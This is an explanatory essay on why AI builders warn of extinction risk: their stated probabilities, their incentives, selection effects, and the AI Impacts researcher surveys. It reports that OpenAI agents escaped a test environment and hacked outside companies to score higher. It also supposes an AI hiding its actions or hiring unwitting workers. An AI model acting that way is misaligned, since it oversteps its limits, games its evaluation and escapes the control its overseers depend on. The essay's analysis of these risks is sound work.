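In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing to build systems they cannot fully control. He wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*. But he was describing the beliefs of thousands of other people, and the comments on the July letter suggest that their views vary a good deal.

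Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend), backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to the Financial Express. This estimate is much clearer than most statements of p(doom) because it specifies extinction and a time limit. Hubinger wrote that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one. He also said that the figure was his own, not Anthropic's, and that the risk from current models is low. His decade runs to 2036 and Coxon's ends about six years earlier, but the Los Angeles Times summary confuses the two by giving Hubinger's figure as the risk "this decade".

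Paul Christiano is a long-standing safety researcher who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on the subject with Amodei. He said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Permanent loss of control need not kill everyone, and "meaningful" could mean almost any probability. But Christiano's claim is more urgent than Hubinger's, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that today's systems are not capable of causing loss of control. The two can be consistent only if he expects capabilities to change very quickly.

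Hinton had told CNN in August that the chance was between 10 and 20 percent. He immediately added that anybody who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is therefore not unusual among people who are worried, though Hinton's range may not cover the same outcome or period. Scribner also gives Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, which is a broader category than extinction.

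Pachocki was more guarded. In an essay of 6 September, he wrote that he did not believe any laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling AI at full speed indefinitely. He gave no probability of extinction, but this is an admission about his own company's work, which he can judge better than the odds of extinction.

### The builders who disagree

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Bengio. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign the extinction statement. He has since left Meta to found a company, AMI Labs. Scribner reports that LeCun now considers any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

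LeCun and Hinton agree that the numbers are guesses, but they rank the risk differently. Hinton and the other 2023 signatories put AI alongside nuclear war, while LeCun puts it far below. But his comparison doesn't imply that the risk is negligible. Someone who thought a nuclear holocaust had a 10 percent chance of happening this century could accept everything LeCun said and still put AI at 1 percent.

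One of the reasons LeCun has given over many years is that the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as a social species, not from intelligence, so a machine could be very intelligent and have no wish to take over. A biologist put nearly the same objection to Hawking in 2015. Hawking replied that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources, which also applies to LeCun's argument. LeCun can answer that engineers choose the goals and can add limits to them, but Hubinger says the problem of doing this reliably remains unsolved.

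LeCun also argues that language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world and cannot plan well, so human-level AI will need a different design that nobody has finished. If he is right, the danger is further off than Coxon thinks, though it may be no smaller when it comes. Most importantly, he expects engineers to develop AI gradually and make it safe as they go, as they did with jet engines. This works if early failures are visible and small enough to survive.

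The events of July 2026 support both sides of that argument. OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a test. Altman said this had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's containment failed, as people worried about extinction would predict. But people found out, nobody died, and the company stopped to fix the problem, which is how LeCun's gradual process should work. That process would fail if a later system hid what it was doing or did irreversible damage on its first escape.

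Other optimists point to past fears. The Los Angeles Times argues that the disasters predicted from nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug mostly failed to happen because people noticed the problem and adjusted. This is decent evidence that societies handle slow and familiar dangers well. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because if a prediction of extinction had come true, no one would be alive to record it.

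Optimists also argue that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, so people could easily crack down on dangerous attempts. This need for humans is a serious obstacle today to any AI trying to operate without us. But cracking down would be easy only if people recognised the attempt. An AI with money and an internet connection could hire workers who don't know what their work is for. Companies are also trying hard to build robots that could replace those workers, though this will take a long time if Rodney Brooks is right about how slowly robots improve.

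### Are the warnings marketing?

The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published the day the one-sentence statement came out, asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Some builders have also questioned the companies' motives. In October 2023 Andrew Ng told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. In the same week LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of the technology. In September 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that cynics still thought the biggest firms were talking up the danger to attract regulation that new competitors would struggle to meet.

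This suspicion is sensible. A large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a small one cannot, and it benefits when investors believe its product is so powerful that it might end the world. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) points out that the laboratories have warned for years while their business grew enormously lucrative. So the warnings don't seem to have hurt their business much.

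But a New York Assembly member quoted by Axios has almost the opposite complaint, that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" in public and paying lobbyists to do the reverse. A company that lobbies against safety rules is not warning people in order to get those rules. Both complaints can sometimes be true, because a company might welcome weak national rules that override strict state ones. Critics still have to say which rules they mean and who would benefit from them.

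Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 letter supporting open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Willison quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but Amodei also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of someone else's. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's business. It might also keep dangerous abilities from spreading, so one can't tell from the policy alone whether it comes from greed or fear.

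The July letter is ambiguous in the same way. Almost half of the first signatures came from Anthropic, and if governments made every company move at the same pace, the leading companies would keep their lead. But a slowdown would also delay the products those companies are borrowing and spending to build. Being thought dangerous has already hurt them. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that official restrictions have suspended or delayed models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

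Makers of dangerous products have more often played down the danger than exaggerated it. Tobacco and asbestos companies denied for decades that their products killed people. AI is different because its power makes it both attractive and frightening, but a company that wanted to advertise that power could talk about curing cancer without warning of extinction.

The charge explains some of what company heads say, but it is a much weaker explanation of everyone else's warnings. Most of the AI scientists who signed in 2023 did not work for the large AI companies. Russell and Shane Legg were giving warnings before there were any chatbots to sell. And if Altman had signed purely for publicity, that would be a reason to ignore his signature, but not Bengio's.

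### Who gains and who loses

Besides money, people want attention, the respect of their colleagues and the feeling that their work is good for the world.

| Who | What warning can bring or cost | What reassuring can bring or cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company heads | They look responsible, their product sounds powerful, and new rules may burden smaller rivals; governments may restrict them too | Regulators stay away and customers stay calm; an accident makes them look reckless |
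| Employees with equity | They may gain influence over policy; they risk their jobs, and a slowdown could lower the value of their shares | They protect their shares and can feel better about their work |
| People who resign | They get attention and perhaps a new career; they give up a salary and often some shares | They gain little, since reporters seldom call a former employee with no complaint |
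| Academics | They attract press and grants for safety research; they may lose industry funding or a later job | They stay on good terms with companies and defend the value of their field |
| Campaigners | Their donations and their sense of purpose depend on the danger | They would lose their cause |
| Sceptics with firms of their own | They invite rules on their own products | They keep rules light and can present a rival's method as a dead end |

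The categories overlap. Song and Dragan were academics in 2023 and are now executives. A professor who hopes to make the same move has some reason not to offend the companies. In 2023, several other signatories held both a university post and a company job. Hinton has been an academic and a company employee, and he later resigned from the company.

Campaigners have a reason to exaggerate, though people tend to think of them as disinterested because they rarely own shares in AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's poll found that only 5 percent of Americans support the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, restated this in Hardin's press release as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll result doesn't support his claim, because a person can reject the status quo without opposing a race, and some respondents may have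 had no opinion.

LeCun's interests changed with his job. At Meta he had a reason to say that AI was safe. But while Meta was spending heavily on language models, he also said they would never reach human-level intelligence, which was awkward for his employer. His new company works on a different approach, so the same opinion now helps him raise money. He held it before it was profitable, which is a good reason to think he believes it.

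### Testimony against interest

American courts exclude most hearsay, but they admit some statements that damage the person who made them, on the theory that people seldom say such things unless they believe them. The same reasoning applies to warnings about AI. A speaker is less likely to be lying if the warning harms them and brings them little in return.

Company heads do not do very well by this standard, because they have given up little by issuing their warnings so far. Altman gave up more by pausing training than by signing in 2023, so the pause is better evidence of whether he is worried. Employees who speak out take a greater personal risk. In an earlier letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign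 open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later dropped the condition. His refusal is very hard to explain as marketing for OpenAI.

Hinton's case is more mixed. He gave up his job at Google, but he was 75 and near the end of his career, and his warnings have made him far more famous than his research did. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, which few scientists would say for publicity. But it can also be flattering to think that one's invention could end the world. The Center for AI Safety quoted Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, in its press release, and being compared to him makes a researcher seem more important than being credited with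 improving online advertising.

Making a sacrifice to speak out is good evidence that a speaker is sincere, but not that the speaker is right. Members of doomsday sects have sold their houses before a predicted end of the world that didn't come. Kokotajlo's sacrifice shows that he meant what he said about OpenAI, but anyone checking his claims still has to look at his arguments and forecasts. There is also a selection effect, because only people who are unusually sure will give up a lot to speak. A colleague of Coxon's who had thought just as hard and decided that the risk was small would have stayed in the job, and no newspaper would have written about it.

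### The double bind

Brooks complained in 2017 that people who warn about AI don't work on it. Now people who work on it are warning too, and critics reply that these people have a product to sell. Those who leave their companies can be accused of seeking attention, and professors of seeking grants. Each complaint is fair about some people. Scott Alexander pointed out in 2015 that a reader who dismisses people on all of these grounds has nobody left to listen to.

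Suppose that AI is on course to kill everyone in one possible world and is perfectly safe in another. In both worlds some people warn about AI, and each of them either works on it or doesn't. A reader who dismisses both groups will dismiss every warning in either world, so the dismissal gives no information about which world we live in. The reader might still be right, but only because AI happened to be safe.

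The same rule would also dismiss the sceptics, since LeCun has a company to promote and a sceptic with no connection to AI would count as ignorant. It would be no better to be gullible and trust insiders because they are informed and outsiders because they are independent. The mathematicians who wrote to Paul Nurse invited the second kind of trust when they mentioned their distance from AI companies. But a reader who trusted both groups would have to believe both Hubinger and LeCun, who disagree.

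It makes more sense to discount what AI builders say than to dismiss it, and to discount only the claims that their particular interests would lead them to make. Amodei's interest is a reason for doubt when he asks for a crackdown on distillation. There is much less reason for doubt when Anthropic's head of alignment science admits that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, because a company gains very little from customers knowing that.

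## Why do some of the scientists who warn work on AI while others do not?

The scientists who warn about AI started in different fields, and they disagree about what a worried person should do. A physicist who fears AI can campaign from outside the field or take up AI research. A computer scientist with the same fear can change topic, quit, or build powerful AI in the hope of doing it more safely than a rival would. People make these choices partly because of what they already believe, so the opinions of those who build AI reflect more than what they learned from building it.

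### From cosmology to machine learning

Max Tegmark, who co-wrote Hawking's first article on AI, studied the universe for 25 years. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2022), *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*, he recalls resolving on 1 January 2015 to stop complaining about anything he wasn't trying to fix. He had been complaining that hardly anyone took AI safety seriously. He credits the resolution for his work starting the Future of Life Institute and for a conference in Puerto Rico where leading AI researchers discussed the risks. He probably overstates the resolution's role a little, since the institute dates from 2014 and the conference's open letter came out the same January.

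Some of his reasons come from physics, such as the point he made with Hawking that no physical law prevents machines from surpassing us. He also says physicists are proud of giving the world lasers and feel guilty about its 13,000 hydrogen bombs. Rees also came to AI through the study of catastrophic risks, but he never took up AI research.

In about 2016, Tegmark moved his group at MIT to machine learning, hoping to make AI systems easier to understand and therefore to trust. In his favourite project, the group gave a program data from 100 famous or complicated physics equations and had it search for the formulas. The program took an hour to work out that planets move in ellipses, which had taken Johannes Kepler four years.

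Tegmark therefore now both builds AI and warns about it. But he was worried before he built any, so his technical work can't be what persuaded him.

### From AI research to safety research

Stuart Russell worked on AI before he warned about it. The textbook he co-wrote came out in 1995, according to the Carnegie Council (2020), and he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stuart Russell*. He thinks it is a mistake to build AI the usual way, by giving a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can. He wants machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it by watching them. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, because a person reaching for the off switch gives it evidence of what people want. Since Russell believes the design is at fault, it makes sense for him to stay in the field and work on a better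 one.

Yoshua Bengio changed course later, and he describes the change in detail in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He began research in 1986 and for most of his career thought of it as pure science. He read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood the argument, but he writes that he went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and that people would enjoy the benefits long before then.

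When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. Its successor, GPT-4, was visibly better at reasoning, and he thought this probably came from more computing power and data, not from any new principle. He was also working on a method to improve deliberate reasoning in neural networks, which made the remaining gap to human-level AI look even smaller. He cut his estimate for reaching it to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He also concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, and that he and everyone else had been racing towards building one.

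In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, and planned to step down as scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, to concentrate on it, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. LawZero is working on what he calls Scientist AI. Today's language models learn to imitate what people write and then to produce answers that people reward, and Bengio thinks both stages can give them goals that nobody chose. His system would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It would treat "someone said the Earth is flat" as a fact about the speaker that needs explaining, not as information about the Earth. Bengio explains in *Introducing LawZero* that developers could then ask it whether an action another AI proposes is likely to cause harm, and block the action if so.

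Bengio is probably the clearest first-hand case, apart from Hinton and Coxon, of someone who gave up a line of AI work because it was dangerous. He still builds AI, though, and now hopes to turn Scientist AI into an agent too. People who refuse to enter the field are harder to find, because a student who reads about the danger and goes into medicine instead has no reason to announce it.

He told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, that he took so long because "you want to feel good about your work." He added, "It's not money." He said love for his children and grandchild finally outweighed his wish to look away. If he is right about himself, years of technical work delayed his judgement of the risk instead of improving it, which is awkward for people who build AI.

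The same wish could be affecting him now. Fortune (2026) reports that he felt "desperate" three years earlier and has become much more hopeful, largely because of his work at LawZero. He attributes the change to mathematical results about when Scientist AI would be safe. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that critics doubt the guarantees would hold in practice or that the system would be ready in time. He could feel better because he believes he has found a solution and runs the organisation developing it, whether or not the solution works.

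### Building it because others will

Dario Amodei began as a biologist, hoping to treat diseases that had affected his family. He moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up that work, and soon faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He decided against treating AI as a roll of the dice, because the probability of disaster depends on how developers train and test their systems and whether they hold back a dangerous one, so it matters who the developers are.

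Anthropic, the company he runs, applies the same reasoning to itself. It argues that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety among the leaders. It calls this "a calculated bet" in a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a scornful commenter on Hacker News.

The belief that taking part can lower the risk largely explains why anyone would build something that might kill everyone. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if she stays out of it, and a 19 percent chance if she joins a careful company. She should join, even though she thinks the work is terribly dangerous. But if her company's success would make its rivals hurry, raising the chance to 22 percent, she should stay out. She can't measure the difference she makes, and her salary and career make 19 percent seem more plausible to her than 22.

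One reason to work on AI is competition, since refusing to build a dangerous technology doesn't prevent it if a dozen others are willing. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that staying out may leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is a serious argument for one company deciding on its own, but a much weaker excuse for all of them. If three companies each build because the other two will, each is right about the others, but together they create the race they say they can't avoid. Bengio describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is rational for itself and all end up worse off.

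*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also rejects the idea that the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. Amodei now seems to agree at least in part. In September 2026 he asked companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limiting the pace of progress, and governments to seek worldwide agreement, although he also insisted that China must not overtake the United States while they slow down. Some of that coordination needs government support to be legal, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he succeeds, the race was not inevitable, though he could fairly answer that one company refusing to build would not have stopped it.

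Some scientists who warn about AI work on it because they want influence over its safety. A company with a leading model can study dangers that nobody else can. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. The experience of Bengio's LawZero gives this some support. It has raised about $35 million and can train small models or adapt existing ones, but a full-scale version of Scientist AI would cost billions. Amodei also hopes that a careful company that makes money will push its rivals to compete on safety.

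The usual objection is that a race changes the people who enter it. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. In 2023, it said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. In September 2026, Karpf wrote that it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and later released models that the company itself said did so. The writer wants employees to treat Anthropic as an ordinary AI company.

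In *Anthropic*, a note on the 2023 statement, Andy Matuschak complained that the statement did not discuss the incentives of founders, funders and employees to go faster, or explain why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The statement does admit that safety research might speed up dangerous technology, and calls the problem a balancing act, but it doesn't tell an outsider how to recognise when the balance has gone wrong. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. This is a small piece of evidence that a leading company can influence its rivals, though Altman said his company had been discussing the subject for weeks.

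Some scientists who warn about AI work on it because of its potential benefits. Amodei, for example, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying AI also leads to deaths, and anyone who wants to slow it down has to take that seriously.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner, choosing for all of humanity, would accept in return for the growth AI could bring. They find that, with a realistic dislike of risk, the planner may prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work unless the risk can be eliminated. The answer reverses only if there is no upper limit to how well off a person can be at any one time, because enough wealth could then make up for a real chance of extinction.

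A cruder calculation shows why the limit matters. Suppose extinction scores 0, the best possible life scores 100, and life today scores 95. AI can add at most 5 points, so the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below 5 percent. If life today scores 50, the threshold rises to 50 percent. A healthy person in a rich country is presumably nearer to 95, and someone dying of a disease that AI might cure is much lower. These two people could agree about the danger and still disagree about whether to build AI. But everyone would bear the risk, and most people have not been asked whether to take it.

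The benefit argument also doesn't show that AI has to arrive as fast as possible. Amodei himself thinks that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. And unlike a planner, he can't refuse on everyone's behalf, so he still needs the competition argument to explain why he builds now.

### Who goes into AI

Because beliefs affect career choices, the proportion of AI builders who are worried can be misleading even if all of them are honest. Suppose 200 of 1,000 scientists think the risk from AI is high. If fear keeps people away, 10 percent of the worried scientists might go into AI, compared with 40 percent of the others. If fear instead attracts people who want to help, 40 percent of the worried might go into AI, compared with 10 percent of the others.

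| | Fear keeps people away | Fear attracts people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worried builders | 20 | 80 |
| Other builders | 320 | 80 |
| Share of builders who are worried | 5.9% | 50% |
| Share of non-builders who are worried | 27.3% | 14.3% |

The true share among the scientists is 20 percent in both cases, and nobody has changed their mind. A journalist who interviewed only builders would report either that experts dismiss the danger or that they are evenly split. Interviewing only non-builders would be misleading too. If fear keeps people from building AI, non-builders will worry more than builders do, which is the pattern Brooks complained about in 2017. He explained it by what builders know, but it would appear even if building AI taught them nothing about the risk.

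Only the ratio between the two groups' rates of entry matters. Worried people start out outnumbered 4 to 1. If they are a quarter as likely as the others to enter the field, they end up outnumbered 16 to 1, and if they are four times as likely, the two groups end up equal in size.

Researchers who joined the field before about 2015 to make machines see, translate or play games probably resemble the first version, since someone who feared the results had little reason to apply. Safety teams and organisations such as LawZero almost certainly resemble the second. Anthropic may too, because its founders said they started it partly out of concern that AI would not go well. Its employees also signed the July 2026 letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, but those signatures could as easily reflect what colleagues talk about at work as what people believed when they applied.

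There is some evidence that people choose to work on AI because of their beliefs, though it concerns beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive, not whether it will be dangerous. In AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the median researcher working directly on artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across most tasks) expected it about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI Impacts suspects that people who expect quick success are more likely to join the subfield, but concedes that the specialists may know more. The samples are also small, with only 13 statements from the specialists and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000.

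"Optimistic" in that comparison means expecting human-level AI soon. Someone can expect that and also be terrified, as Coxon was, so we cannot tell from the finding whether fear keeps people out of AI or draws them in.

People also select themselves when they decide whether to speak. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a hypothetical in which ten authors write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the rest will not, so a reader who collects their predictions will find only early ones. Warnings are probably skewed in a similar way. People also leave the field selectively. When Hinton and Coxon quit, their companies lost two worried employees, which very slightly lowered the average level of worry among those who remained.

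Someone who changes their mind after years in the field is better evidence, because their reasons for joining can't explain the new opinion. Bengio joined without any fear of AI and became afraid after seeing what it could do. But one famous example doesn't show how most people's views change. A good test would ask students about the risk before they chose a field, then ask all of them again ten years later, including those who didn't go into AI.

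## What do the largest surveys of AI researchers find, and how sound are they?

About half of the AI researchers who answer the largest surveys see at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Most respondents also think that advanced AI is more likely to turn out well than badly. The surveys are good evidence that worry is common among AI researchers, including those who never speak about it in public, but they don't reliably establish any exact probability, because the answers change with differences in wording that should not matter.

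AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace's team writes to every author it can find on a fixed list, whatever their views, so it reaches researchers who haven't spoken publicly. Open letters, by contrast, attract people who agree with them, and reporters call people who have something to say. The survey still can't correct for differences between people who choose to go into AI and those who don't.

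### How the surveys work

The list consists of people who recently published at leading AI venues, at first only the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal and wrote to around 20,000 people, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's October 2025 defence of the survey's methods. Nearly everyone on the list is a builder in the broad sense of doing technical research on AI. But many may never have got anything to work "at product level", the experience that Rodney Brooks thought gave builders their sense of proportion.

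The response rate was 17 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023. Each respondent saw a randomly chosen subset of the questions. Two large groups chosen this way should hold similar opinions, so if they answer two versions of a question very differently, the wording is probably responsible.

Nearly all respondents answered two questions that mention extinction. For one, they assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. The survey defines HLMI as the stage when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents then divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

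The other question comes in three versions, and each person sees one. The general version asks how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asks how likely that outcome is to result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds a time limit to the general version, "within the next 100 years". The 2016 survey had only the question with five outcomes.

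### What the researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds and was published in a journal in October 2025. AI Impacts published the December 2024 round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its notice calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake, since the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. The 2024 figures below come from press accounts, not the paper itself. The Hungarian news site Portfolio has the fullest account, and the Czech site Smartmania gives the same main results in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

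| Year | Respondents | Question | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | – | – | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 14% | 48% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 9% | 38% | 2047 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 2047 |
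| 2024 | 1,580 | Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 10% | 18.3% | – | 2042 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | Extinction or disempowerment, all three versions | 10% | 18.2% | 51% | 2042 |

A dash marks a figure missing from the accounts cited here. The respondent numbers are for each whole round, and fewer people answered each question. The mean of 16.2 percent comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) and covers the 1,321 people who saw the general version.

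In 2023 the median estimate was 5 percent on the general version, the version limited to 100 years and the question with five outcomes, and 10 percent on the version about losing control. The share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent ranged from 38 percent on the five-outcome question to 51 percent on the version about losing control.

Grace and colleagues found that 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and more than half of the pessimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. Most researchers therefore don't fit into camps of believers and deniers, since a typical respondent thinks AI will probably be good for humanity but might be a disaster.

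The public debate also seems to have influenced the answers less than one might expect. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, ChatGPT appeared and hundreds of researchers signed the statement on extinction. Respondents in 2023 expected HLMI 13 years sooner than those in 2022. Yet the average chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, when it should have risen if they had been repeating the headlines.

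### Did the risk double in 2024?

For the December 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general version of the question rose from 5 to 10 percent, but this doesn't necessarily mean researchers had become twice as worried.

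Respondents had become only slightly more worried. In 2023, 47 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more on this version of the question, and the median was 5 percent, so at least half gave 5 percent or less and no more than about 3 percent chose a number in between. With so few answers between 5 and 10, the median stays at 5 until about half of respondents give 10 or more, and then it jumps. A rise of three or four percentage points in the share giving 10 or more would have been enough, and chance alone could produce a change that small in samples of this size. The mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3 percent, which is a better indication of how much opinion moved, if it moved at all.

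The 2024 respondents disagreed about how fast AI should progress. The survey asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Portfolio reports that 34 percent chose faster, 34 percent slower and 29 percent the current pace. In 2023, slightly more people had wanted faster progress than slower. The share who wanted "much slower" progress rose from 5 to 9 percent. So a researcher can think that AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and still want it sooner, perhaps because they think it might cure diseases or that slowing down would not make it safer.

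Everyone in the 2024 round answered before the events of 2025 and 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked other companies, and Anthropic's head of alignment science put the risk of extinction above 10 percent. Their answers therefore don't show what researchers think now. Researchers might be more worried because of the escapes, or less worried because they have worked alongside much more capable systems without disaster. The news site Cybernews polled only 103 people in October 2026, and nearly four in ten of them wanted the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

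### Who answers?

The most common criticism is that few people respond, and those who do may be more worried than those who don't. In 2023, 15 percent of the people invited took part. Grace answers that this is normal. A review of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent, with much lower rates for long mailing lists, so she would have expected about 10 percent. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got only 4 percent. But a normal response rate doesn't show that respondents' views are typical of everyone invited.

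A fairly modest response bias could change the headline median. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up about half of the people invited. With any stronger bias, the median for everyone invited would be below 5 percent.

The finding that many researchers see a serious risk is much sturdier. On the general version of the question, 47 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. Even if these people were twice as likely to reply as the rest, with response rates of about 23 percent and 11 or 12 percent, the true share would still be about 31 percent of those who publish at the leading venues.

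Grace gives several reasons to think the bias is not so large. The invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and does not mention risk. People who open the survey can look at three pages before they have to answer anything, and only the third mentions extinction. About 15 percent of them leave without answering. Of those who answer at least one question, 95 percent finish. If sceptics were leaving because of the extinction questions, many more people should have dropped out when they reached them.

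The team also pays respondents $50, which gives people with no particular interest in the subject a reason to reply. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including that of MIRI, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, and saw no clear effect on who replied, though she admits that this was not a careful experiment. She also says that people who work on AI safety are probably keener than others to take part, and that a few have written to make sure their colleagues had received an invitation. But only about 10 percent of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs, so the sample cannot include very many such people.

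Her best evidence comes from respondents at the other end of that scale, who had given the subject little or very little thought, meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. AI Impacts analyzed this group separately and found that their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent, so activists can't have produced the figure.

That is a convincing reply to the charge of activism, but it is also a reason to give the number less weight. Researchers who have barely thought about the question may say 5 percent simply because that is what an intelligent person writes down for a disaster that seems unlikely but not absurd. The respondents who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers. They may have learned something about the risk, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

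Other differences between those who replied and those who did not either had little effect on the results or biased them in the opposite direction. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average person to reply, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But they made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the overall results much. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so including them in proportion would slightly raise the survey's estimates of those risks.

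These checks cover the 2023 round. The response rate was lower in 2024, and Portfolio mentions that researchers at frontier laboratories are probably underrepresented, perhaps increasingly so, because their companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey takes its names. These researchers can observe the most capable systems more closely than almost anyone else, and their estimates might be higher or lower than the average. Grace suggests a good way to test for bias in who responds: offer some randomly chosen people far more than $50. If the extra money brought in people who gave much lower probabilities, critics would have been right about the bias.

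### What outcome do people have in mind?

Scientific American reported that at least one respondent regretted taking part in the survey, objecting that the questions are vague about the AI systems involved and include no explanation of how such systems would drive humanity extinct.

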